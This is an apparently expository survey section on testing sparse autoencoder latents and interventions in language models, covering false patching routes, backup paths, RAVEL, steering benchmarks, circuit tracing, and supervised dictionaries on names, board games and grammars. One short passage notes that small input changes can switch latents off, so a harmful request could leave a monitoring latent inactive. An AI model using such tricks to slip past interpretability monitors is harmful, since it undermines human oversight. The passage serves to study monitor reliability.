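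Keeping the error may also keep part of the feature under study. If a latent captures only half of a concept's strength, the other half remains in the error after the ablation. Part of the concept may also remain in another latent. For example, removing the "starts with S" latent would leave that information in another latent when the model is tested on "short". The ablation therefore measures what the latent contributes, which may be less than what the concept contributes.

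### A patch that creates its own route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a less obvious way patching can fail. Two coordinates are enough to show it. This time the first coordinate carries a concept, with 1 for present and −1 for absent, but the later layers use only the second coordinate, which is zero on every normal input. On normal inputs the activation is therefore either (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the output is 0 in both cases.

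To patch along a direction v of length one, researchers shift an activation h until it extends as far along v as the source activation does:

h_patched = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v.

Suppose h = (−1, 0), h_source = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1)/√2. The components of h and h_source along v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1) to h. The result is (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1.

The patch took the difference between the activations in the coordinate that the model ignores and wrote part of it into the coordinate that the model reads. Someone who saw only the output might wrongly conclude that the model reads the concept along v. Patching along the first axis alone would not affect the output, and patching along the second would change nothing, since both activations are zero there. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like the second one dormant.

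Their own toy network adds a third coordinate, which also gives it a real route from input to output. For an input x, the hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Patching the third coordinate from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the output alone doesn't show which patch used the real route.

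### Who gets the milk in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving some milk to someone. Each sentence stops just before the recipient's name, and the model correctly fills in "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced much of the computation. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use that information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute almost nothing.

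The researchers searched for directions for the name's position using distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. They searched in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the percentage by which each patch reduced the correct name's logit lead over the wrong name. Above 100 per cent, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

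| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Along only the part that the next components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its hidden space has no effect on anything later in the model. The direction found there relied heavily on this part of the space. When the researchers removed that part from the direction, most of the effect disappeared. When they copied the whole MLP activation, which contains everything the direction could carry, the model became slightly more confident in the correct name.

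The residual-stream direction lost little of its effect in the same test. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to. Distributed alignment search can therefore find either a direction the model uses or one it doesn't.

Perhaps the best evidence against the MLP direction is that, in a control, the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Such directions therefore can't depend on anything the MLP learned. Memorisation can't explain the original result either, because the researchers tested the original direction on sentences with new names, objects and wording.

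They expect false routes in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. Such an MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction in its ignored space will probably track the signal. Another direction, which later layers do read, will be able to reproduce the signal's effect, and combining the two directions is enough to create a false route.

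In a similar experiment on facts in GPT-2 XL, patching along a single direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished without the ignored part of that direction. This may help explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Hase and colleagues had found that such edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 these edits closely resemble edits along a single direction with a large ignored part, so they could succeed by opening a route the model doesn't normally use.

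### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that the effect is common but rejected the word "illusion". They regard it as a fact about how networks arrange their representations. Some of them developed distributed alignment search, and one of those developers, Atticus Geiger, also co-authored the 2024 version of the paper by Makelov, Lange and colleagues.

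Their first objection is that the test for false routes can reject a real one. In the three-coordinate network, the third coordinate is the real route, and the part of it that the output reads is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the real route seems to depend on a part that the output ignores.

But the patching formula requires a vector of length one, and this one has a length of about 0.45. After rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the real route passes. Wu and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they state in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy worse. The false route also passes after rescaling, which is a different weakness in the test. This network's output depends on only one direction, so removing the part of each route that doesn't affect the output leaves both routes with that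 direction. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on 768 dimensions.

The objection's more general point is sound. Inputs naturally differ along directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model uses may include a component that those layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues also concede that the distinction between real and false routes is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the hidden layer can swap them. For GPT-2, they assume that MLPs and attention heads are separate parts with different functions.

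The second objection is that the MLP direction hardly worked. Patching along it changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any structure. When they repeated the search, they got about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually contribute to a task, and that three with an effect of this size would change the answer. GPT-2 normally favours the correct name by about 33 to 1, and patching cuts the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, which lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. So a researcher who counted changed answers would not have been misled, but one who measured logits, as many do, might have been.

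Wu and colleagues make a stronger case about the experiment on facts. Each direction was fitted to one pair of facts and tested on the same pair, so it might only insert the answer it was trained to produce. According to the 2024 version, the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. But this objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new sentences for testing.

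Makelov and colleagues also can't rule out that the MLP contains two directions that the model really uses but whose effects cancel out. They consider this unlikely, partly because of the random weights and partly because it would be surprising if every MLP on such a path contained two strong effects that cancel almost exactly.

An SAE latent seems less likely to create a false route than a direction found by searching for effects. An SAE learns directions along which activations vary, so in the two-coordinate example it would learn (1, 0) rather than the diagonal. The risk returns when researchers pick the few latents, out of thousands, that have the largest effect on the output, or raise a latent far above its normal range. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where researchers train many SAEs, because everything that earlier layers contribute at a token has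 to pass through it.

### When a used variable looks idle

An ablation can also have no effect even though the model uses the variable. Suppose a network computes

y = a + max(0, b − a),

and a and b both equal 2 on a certain input. The second term is zero, so a supplies the whole output. If someone deletes a, the second term rises to 2 and the output stays the same. It would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't use a.

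Language models have similar backups. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that take over when the main name-copying heads are disabled, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that later components in a larger language model could partly compensate for a deleted layer. In both cases, the edit activates a normally inactive path, as it does in a false route, but here the path hides an effect instead of producing one.

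Researchers can look for backups by deleting several candidates together. Deleting both a and b lowers y to 0. But an SAE with 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs, so testing all of them is impractical.

Researchers can also hold the later components at their normal values during the ablation. With the second term fixed at zero, deleting a lowers y from 2 to 0. This measures only the direct effect, so it would miss a variable that works by influencing those later components. Raising a variable can also reveal that it matters. Raising a from 2 to 4 raises y from 2 to 4, because the backup adds nothing when a is larger than b.

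### Paris, Tokyo and the facts that should stay the same

An edit that changes the intended answer may also change many others. RAVEL, a test introduced by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), measures both effects. Suppose researchers think that certain latents encode which country a city is in. They run the model on a prompt about Tokyo and copy those latents' values into a run about Paris. The model should now answer "Japan" when asked which country Paris is in, but still answer "French" when asked what language people speak there.

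The cause score is the share of questions about the chosen attribute whose answer switches to the second city's. The isolation score is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer stays the same. RAVEL averages the two. Copying every latent could give a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, while copying none would give 0 and 1. Both strategies are useless but average 0.5, so researchers need to report the two scores separately.

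A good isolation score rules out a crude edit that makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect. But the score assumes that the model stores a city's attributes separately. If the model works out the language from the country, editing its real country variable should also change French to Japanese, which RAVEL would count as a failure. An edit could also pass both parts of the test through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, if that pathway affected only the answer about countries. Korznikov and colleagues used partly random SAEs to check how much training contributes, and these did about as well as trained ones.

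### What the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed

The best-known example of steering uses Templeton and colleagues' latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. They held it at ten times its highest observed activity while Claude 3 Sonnet answered questions. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Anthropic later let the public talk to a version of the model with the latent turned up.

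The demonstration showed that the latent's direction has a strong and specific effect on the output, and that the latent's label correctly described that effect. It didn't show that the model depends on the latent when it discusses the bridge normally, or that the SAE had found a better direction than simpler methods would have.

Researchers often make that comparison with a difference in means. They average the model's activations on texts with the concept, then subtract the average on texts without it. This requires labelled examples but no SAE. *AxBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compared the two approaches on Gemma 2, using concepts taken mostly from the descriptions of SAE latents. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model best, and the SAEs were not competitive. A difference in means was also better than the SAEs at detecting concepts.

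Lamsiyah and colleagues report more results from CLaS-Bench, the benchmark for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Its score is the harmonic mean of how often the model uses the language and how relevant its answers are, averaged over 32 languages:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, original activations | 84.5 |
| Editing language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Asking in English for the language | 67.7 |
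| Direction from a linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, SAE latents | 42.3 |

The SAE method kept the reconstruction error, so information lost in reconstruction can't simply explain its low score. The difference in layers might still explain part of the gap. The benchmark used layer 20 for the original activations and layer 25 for the latents. SAEs were available for only five layers, but these included layer 20, so a comparison at the same layer would have been possible.

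Poor steering is also weak evidence that a latent doesn't match a feature. Researchers usually choose a latent by what activates it, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that this often fails to predict what the latent causes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) reported that steering improved two- to threefold when they discarded latents with little effect on the relevant output. A difference in means, by contrast, includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of texts, so it may steer the model well by pushing several of its variables at once, even if the direction isn't one of those variables.

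Steering a model by constantly amplifying its refusal latents can also impair unrelated abilities, according to Lamsiyah and colleagues. This might mean that the latents have several functions, or only that the edit was too strong.

### Following an effect through the model

The false route in GPT-2 would be hard to detect from the final answer, because the answer is still correct. Researchers can learn more by predicting what should happen at intermediate steps.

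In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced which latents contribute to tasks such as making a verb agree with its subject. Testing each latent separately would take too long, so they first estimated its effect on a chosen output measure m:

effect ≈ (z_other − z) × ∂m/∂z.

Here z is the latent's activity on one input, z_other is its activity on a contrasting input, and the last factor is how steeply m rises with z. They kept the latents with the largest effects and estimated the links between them in a similar way. To test the circuit, they set everything outside the circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

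The circuits include the SAEs' errors as separate parts, so whatever the latents miss remains visible. A circuit can therefore preserve the model's performance while relying partly on errors that nobody has interpreted. The choice of latents as parts is also open to question. Marks and colleagues needed far fewer latents than neurons, but Arora and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits are sparse in neurons as well.

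How useful a circuit is can depend on how a prompt is worded. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment in which amplifying a sentiment circuit in Gemma 2 2B raised its F1 score from 45 to 82 with one prompt template but only from 86 to 89 with another. The second prompt left less room for improvement, so the smaller gain doesn't show that the circuit mattered less.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single activation. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the latents influence one another linearly and the strength of each link is easy to compute. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents lead to the answer.

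Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, the researchers check it by editing latents in the model itself. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph linked latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, and these to latents that promote the word "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group lowered the activity of the Austin group. Replacing the Texas group with latents for California changed the answer to Sacramento.

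The effect on the Austin group makes this better evidence than a changed answer alone, because a false route might reach the same output without passing through the predicted intermediate step. The graphs don't explain why attention moved information where it did, since the method holds attention patterns fixed. The researchers also reported gaining satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

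### Reading a latent's role from its weights

Researchers can also study a latent's role by examining the weights around it. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each latent's encoder direction with the model's token embeddings to see which input tokens could activate it. They use vocabulary projection, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, to see which output tokens it promotes. They also project the decoder direction onto the next layer's attention heads, where it might change what a token attends to or how much attention it receives. None of this requires example texts or a language model to write descriptions.

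A latent counts as semantic if the ten tokens it promotes most have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 qualified, with more in the first and last layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none qualified in the earliest layers, but more than half did in the last. The encoder comparison showed the reverse for Llama, with many matches in early layers and few in later ones. Gemma uses the same matrix for input and output tokens and Llama doesn't, which would explain why the two comparisons differ only in Llama.

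Liu and Deng then deleted 100 semantic latents in each tested layer, each on the text that activated it most. As a control for each, they deleted a non-semantic latent of matched size that was active at the same position. Deleting the semantic latent had the larger effect on the logit of its top token in 88 to 100 per cent of the pairs, depending on the layer. The median effects were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

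Liu and Deng selected the semantic latents for pointing at particular tokens and then measured a token of that kind, so the comparison partly favours those latents by design. But the deletions confirm that the weights predict real effects. The result doesn't imply that the model ignores the other three quarters of latents in Gemma. They might guide attention or supply information to a later MLP without favouring any recognisable word.

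This approach comes closer to Heimersheim's idea that someone should be able to recognise a feature from the model's weights, though the latents still come from an SAE trained on text. Weights alone show what a direction would do if it were active, but not whether it becomes active in normal runs. The dormant coordinate in the two-coordinate example has a strong connection to the output, yet it never affects a normal run.

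### Small changes that alter the latents

Researchers can also change the input and see whether the latents and the model respond together. In *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used optimisation to find small changes to a text that would alter which latents are active. In most settings they tested, they could manipulate the latents without changing the language model's own activations much.

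A latent can switch off when the activation hardly moves, because the SAE's encoder applies a threshold that the model may not use. Later layers then receive nearly the same information as before, so the latent switching off doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the concept.

Such a switch matters less if the latent was only just active, because the latent then contributed little to the reconstruction. It matters more when people use latents to monitor a model, because someone could write a harmful request that leaves the relevant latent inactive. Researchers would have to compare the model's answers on the original and altered texts, and repeat the intervention on both, to find out whether the model's own variable also changed.

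## Sentences, board games and formal languages: models with partly known variables

To judge an edit, researchers need to know which variable it should have changed. They know every variable in synthetic activations, but no later layer uses those activations. As a compromise, they can study a trained model on one of a few narrow tasks where they have good reason to think they know some of the variables it uses.

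The best-studied example is indirect object identification, the task from the experiment on who gets the milk. GPT-2 Small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs on this task with a dictionary they built from the variables they believed the model uses.

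### A dictionary built from labels

They described each sentence by three attributes: the recipient's name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and whether the recipient's name comes first or second. They took these attributes from Wang and colleagues, who had identified 26 attention heads involved in the task.

Makelov and colleagues ran GPT-2 on 20,000 such sentences and recorded the activations of those heads. For each value of each attribute they computed a vector, such as

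u(recipient = Mary) = average activation when the recipient is Mary − average activation over all sentences.

They could then approximate any activation as

â = overall average + u(recipient) + u(repeated name) + u(order).

They call this a supervised feature dictionary. As in an SAE, the reconstruction is a sum of a few vectors from a long list, but here exactly three vectors are active each time, and each has a fixed strength.

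Changing Mary to Alex means subtracting Mary's vector and adding Alex's. The overall average cancels, so the edit is the average activation for Alex minus the average for Mary. This is a difference in means, the method that beat SAEs at steering.

Including an attribute does little harm if the activations contain no linear trace of it, because its vectors shrink towards zero as the number of sentences grows. A redundant attribute does more harm because the reconstruction includes the same information twice. If the list also included the recipient's initial, for example, this would happen to whatever names beginning with M have in common. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors together by least squares when attributes are not independent.

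### Replacing the activations

The researchers first tested whether a dictionary's reconstructions contain what the model needs. They replaced the activations of a group of heads with the reconstructions and measured how much remained of the correct name's logit lead, which is normally about 3.3.

They also did the reverse, removing the reconstruction and leaving only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The score is

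1 − |lead after removal − lead with the average alone| / |normal lead − lead with the average alone|.

For example, if the average alone gave a lead of 0.3 and removing the reconstruction gave a lead of 0.9, the score would be 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. This detects a reconstruction that is good enough for the task but leaves a second copy of the information in the error.

The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. SAEs trained only on sentences from this task did reasonably well, and SAEs trained on general web text did clearly worse. Both tests treat the reconstruction as a whole and don't depend on the three attributes, so they show that the general-text SAEs lost something the model needs, whatever its variables are.

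### Editing one attribute

To test control, the researchers compared each edit with a correct answer. They got this answer by running GPT-2 on a sentence with one change, such as Alex in place of Mary, and copying that activation into the original run. An edit counts as accurate if it leads to the same next token as the copied activation. In the 2024 version of the paper, the supervised edits did so more than 80 per cent of the time. The results for the repeated name are less informative, because making no edit often gave the same token.

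SAE latents have no labels, so a search chose which ones to remove and add, up to a fixed total. The goal was to bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the altered sentence. The edit left the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation. With a total of two, the SAE could remove one latent and add one, like the supervised dictionary.

Counting latents isn't enough, though. An SAE might have a separate latent for every combination of recipient, repeated name and order. With the 216 names in the dataset, that would take about 93,000 latents. Swapping one latent could then turn any sentence into any other, but only by overwriting everything at once. So the researchers also measured how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. If latent i contributes the vector cᵢ, and b is the decoder's constant, its weight is

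cᵢ · (â − b) / ‖â − b‖².

The weights of all active latents add up to 1. In the extreme example, the edit removes a weight of 1, while a good edit of one attribute should remove much less.

The two versions of the paper reach different conclusions. In the 2024 version, SAEs trained on the task could be used to edit the order and, to a small extent, the recipient, but the edits required changing more latents than with the supervised dictionary. With SAEs trained on general text, edits often required changing 32 or more latents, sometimes discarding nearly the whole reconstruction. The 2025 version added gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and TopK SAEs. Both were competitive with the supervised dictionary when only two latents were changed.

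That is a real improvement, but the conditions were favourable. The TopK SAEs were trained only on this task's sentences and had exactly three active latents, one for each attribute. Someone studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know how many active latents to allow.

In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on general text for a small language model of children's stories. They gave the model stories about a child who loved an animal and a sport, each ending "really loved both". Supervised edits to swap the animal made the new one the most likely of six in 73 per cent of cases, close to the 77 per cent achieved by copying in the real activation. Changing up to eight SAE latents did not match that effect.

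### Describing the latents

A supervised vector has a perfect description by construction, so Makelov and colleagues gave the supervised dictionary the harder test of explaining why attention heads attend to particular positions. An attention score is the dot product of two activations, a query and a key. If each is a sum of vectors, the score splits into contributions from pairs of vectors. Most pairs contributed almost nothing, and most of the large contributions matched Wang and colleagues' account.

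The one surprise was that the recipient's vector lowered attention to the recipient in a name-copying head in layer 10. The repeated name's vector also lowered attention to the repeated name, so this head seems to distinguish the two names only by their order. The researchers traced the effect to two heads in layer 9 that had already written the recipient's name. The three attributes therefore led to a new and specific account of a head as well as to good reconstructions, which counts in their favour.

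For each SAE latent, the researchers looked for the best description among the attributes, their combinations and groups of up to ten names. They included groups because a latent may respond to several names. Many latents had an F1 above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. But 216 names form so many possible groups that a high F1 for the best one is weaker evidence than the same score for a description chosen in advance. An intervention in the 2024 version provides stronger support. For SAEs trained on the task, keeping only the latents with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them destroyed much of it.

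### A used variable that SAEs miss

The study's best evidence against SAEs may come from the same layer 10 head. Its queries contain both names, and removing either name changes the logit lead by about 0.5, so the model uses both. Yet across many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the best SAE had a matching latent (F1 of at least 0.5) for 85 per cent of recipients but only 10 per cent of repeated names.

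The recipients' vectors are slightly longer. To test whether this matters, the researchers subtracted part of each recipient's vector from the activations and retrained the SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more repeated names the SAEs found. They call this effect occlusion. Something similar happens in the two-number network, where an SAE with a single latent follows whichever number varies more, but the SAEs here had at least 1,024 latents.

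They also found over-splitting. The order attribute has only two values, but SAEs often gave it ten or more latents, each active on a small set of sentences with no obvious theme. This isn't just noise, because SAEs trained with other seeds or other data found similar latents more often than chance. In a toy model whose activations formed two round clouds, an SAE with many latents reached a lower loss than one with a single latent for each cloud. Better training would therefore not remove over-splitting, just as it would not remove absorption. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that over-splitting need not be a failure, because order may not belong to the best sparse description of the activations.

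### Positions on a board

Board games provide many more labels. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies two small language models, one trained on 20 million random Othello games and the other on 16 million human chess games. The models received only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", but a program can replay the moves and label every board position. For chess this gives 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. The researchers added some strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned (unable to move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it).

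They trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. Coverage takes each property, finds the latent that detects it best, and averages the results:

coverage = average over properties of the highest F1 that any latent achieves.

Board reconstruction is less strict than coverage, because a latent can contribute even if it misses most instances of a property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever one of its latents was active, and calculated the F1 of the resulting board. For example, a latent that is active only when White's king is on g1 and a rook is on f1 adds little to coverage, because it misses most positions with a king on g1. But it predicts both pieces reliably, so it helps to reconstruct the board.

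Coverage also has a floor that depends on how common a property is. If White's king is on e1 in 40 per cent of positions, a latent that is always active has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.57. For rare properties, the floor is near zero.

Some latents were very specific, and one was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Many others tracked only surface details, such as particular tokens in the list of moves. Even the best SAEs scored lower than linear probes on both measures. The probes used the same activations, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

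It is harder to say that the SAEs missed the model's variables. Karvonen and colleagues infer that the models represent the board because they play legal moves (99.8 per cent of the time in chess) and because probes can read the board from their activations. This is good evidence that the models keep track of the position, but not that they have a variable for "knight on f3". A chess model might instead have variables for common groups of pieces, which would lower its SAEs' coverage even if the SAEs had found those variables. Makelov and colleagues raise this objection, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on the researchers' preconceptions.

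Earlier work on Othello shows how much the labels matter. Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe to read the board, but Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes work well if the labels record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, instead of whether it is black or white. Scoring latents against "black disc on d3" would therefore make a latent for the model's own variable look like a poor match.

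### Grammars with known rules

In a formal language, explicit rules generate every string, so researchers know the grammatical role of each symbol. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024), Menon, Shrivastava and colleagues trained SAEs on models of three such languages: correctly nested brackets of two kinds, expressions, and simplified English sentences generated by rules with fixed probabilities.

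Interpretable latents often appeared, but the results were very sensitive to how the SAEs were trained. More importantly, a latent that tracked a feature of the input did not always affect the model's computation. Menon and colleagues conclude that SAE training should reward causal effects directly, and they tried what they describe as a preliminary method for doing so.

Such a mismatch could arise in the bracket language. After "( [ ] [", two brackets are open. A latent that is active exactly when two brackets are open would match a variable of the grammar perfectly. But the only closing bracket allowed next is "]", because the most recent open bracket is "[". The number of open brackets doesn't affect which type must close next, so deleting the latent might leave the model's choice of closing bracket unchanged.

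In that case the SAE would not necessarily be wrong, because the model might not use the variable, just as the two-number network does not use b. A model does not necessarily use every variable of the grammar that produced its training data. The study by Menon and colleagues therefore gives a reason to test each latent's effect even when its labels are exact.

The choice of SAE also affects which grammatical variables appear. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) used the same simplified English with small two-layer transformers, whose activations form clusters for different parts of speech. In every SAE design tested except SpaDE, the paper's own, some latents for different parts of speech tended to be active together. This matters only if the model treats parts of speech as separate variables. The clusters suggest that it does, but they don't show how later layers use them.

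### Finding where to look automatically

The study of names and recipients relied on years of work on one task in one small model, and on a separate SAE for each place the researchers examined. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues tried to remove both requirements with *SAGE*. This is a different system from the SAGE that revises descriptions of latents.

The researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute. For every connection between attention heads, they estimate how much the output would change if the connection carried the value from the other prompt, much as Marks and colleagues did for latents. They average these estimates over 250 pairs, keep the strongest connections, and check them by replacing their values with averages. They then use 10,000 prompts to build a supervised dictionary at those connections, letting the strength of each vector vary.

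To avoid training an SAE for each head, they reuse SAEs trained on the residual stream, to which every head adds its output. They select the active latents whose directions best match a head's output and fit new strengths for them. They use the SAE's encoder only to find candidate latents, so the test measures how useful the directions are but gives little evidence about whether the latents have the right strengths.

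On the task with Mary and John, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on both reconstruction tests, and more than 90 per cent of its edits succeeded. Two public SAEs for GPT-2 did much worse. Editing the repeated name or the order of the names had no significant effect on the model's predictions, even when 16 latents were changed. These SAEs had never been trained on the output of single heads, which might partly explain the poor results. But Makelov and colleagues had similar trouble with SAEs trained directly on each head's output on general text.

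Venhoff and colleagues also tested whether models could continue a repeated pattern of names. In Gemma 2 2B, changing 16 latents produced the intended answer in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, up from none before the edit. Changing only two latents produced it in 25 per cent of cases with an SAE of 65,000 latents and in about 5 per cent with one of 16,000. The larger SAE may have done better because its latents are narrower and a name is a narrow concept, although larger dictionaries had more absorption on first letters.

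The supervised dictionary used as the reference passes its own check, with at least 80 per cent of its edits working on the repeated patterns. But if the automatic search missed an important location, the later tests would not reveal it. The researchers call this search the main constraint on their method.

### Words and their positions

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) used an even simpler setting to compare SAEs trained with and without labels. Every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 possible occupations for the subject and object and five possible verbs. The 159 reference variables were pairs of a word and its position, such as "actor as subject".

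The researchers propose that models build these pairs by combining a vector for the word (the filler) with a vector for the position (the role). In their formula, an activation is a linear transformation of

Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of the word's vector by every entry of the position's vector. The vector for "actor" is thus the same whether the actor is the subject or the object.

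They compared three kinds of SAE: an ordinary TopK SAE, a supervised one with an extra training term that tied each latent to a known pair, and one calculated directly from their fitted formula, without training. They scored each SAE by how often a pair's latent was more active on a sentence containing the pair than on one without it, so chance is 50 per cent. Each cell gives the results in the order ordinary, supervised, calculated.

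| Model | Explained variance | Quality (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.93 | 72.5 / 100.0 / 99.8 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 92.6 / 97.3 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.98 / 0.96 / 0.92 | 80.8 / 99.4 / 99.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 94.1 / 99.8 / 94.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 94.0 / 99.9 / 99.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 97.9 / 99.5 / 99.9 |

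The ordinary SAE for ModernBERT has the best reconstruction of the three and by far the worst match with the known pairs. Supervised SAEs are expected to match better because they were trained with those pairs. Their reconstruction is more informative, since it was only a little worse overall and slightly better on the three language models at the bottom of the table. Ordinary training therefore missed a dictionary that fits the known pairs, even though one existed with similar reconstruction.

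A latent can score high on this measure without distinguishing subject from object. Suppose a latent is active on "actor" in either position. It would score about 99 per cent for "actor as subject", because the actor is the object in only about one in 77 of the sentences where it isn't the subject. Testing the latent on sentences with the actor as object would show that it ignores position. The ordinary SAEs score well below 99 per cent even though the measure is this lenient.

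Zhang and McCoy checked their reference by intervening on three language models. They gave the models text such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and compared the effects of ordinary patching with those of patches calculated from their formula. The effects correlated at 0.9998 or higher across layers and token positions. Some of that agreement is expected, because ordinary patching has little effect at many positions, and a small calculated change will have little effect there either. The result supports their account of words and positions as a whole, but doesn't show that the models use any particular SAE latent.

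Under their own theory, the pairs in the reference list may not be basic units, because the model may build "actor as subject" from a word and a position. In an exploratory experiment, the formula still worked for pairs left out of its training data, which suggests that the model does use these parts. An SAE that found the words and positions separately could then be closer to the model than one that found all 159 pairs.

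### When the list of variables is wrong

In all these studies, the reference is a hypothesis about the model, so a mismatch could come from a problem with the SAE or with the list of variables. Makelov and colleagues tried one list that worked badly, which described each sentence by its first, second and third names (Mary, John and John in the sentence about Mary and John). This list contains all the information in the original three attributes, since a reader can work out the recipient from it. But the supervised dictionary built from it approximated the model's behaviour poorly. The repeated name is the one that matches the third, and a sum of one vector per name cannot express a match. If they had compared SAEs with this list alone, they might have blamed the SAEs for failing to find variables that the model doesn't have.

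A good result for the supervised dictionary rules out that kind of mistake, so it is the most useful check in this group of studies. But it doesn't show that the list of attributes is the only right one. The researchers also tried attributes that tie each name to its place in the sentence, and got almost the same reconstructions.

More troublingly, the autoencoder could have one latent for each pair of neighbours in a circle of names that includes Alex, Mary, John and Mike in that order. Mary would activate "Alex or Mary" and "Mary or John", whose directions add up to the vector for Mary. If all names are equally common, each of these latents has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1 for Mary, so its F1 is only 0.67. Changing Mary to John would still take just two steps, removing "Alex or Mary" and adding "John or Mike".

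Makelov and colleagues think the SAEs in their study learned something closer to latents for overlapping groups of names than to one latent per name. They designed their control test to be fair to such a dictionary, so it accepts any latents that produce the right edit. For the same reason, the test can't show whether the model's own variables are single names or overlapping groups. Both kinds of dictionary produce the same vector for Mary, so editing the whole vector has the same effect.

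## Random dictionaries and untrained models as controls

Makelov and colleagues could test their list of variables because other researchers had already studied that one task closely. Nobody has such a list for most of what a language model does, so researchers rely on general scores such as explained variance and automated interpretability. They can still check these scores by computing them for something that had no chance to learn what the scores are meant to detect. If a score is still high in that case, a high score elsewhere is not enough to show that anything was learned.

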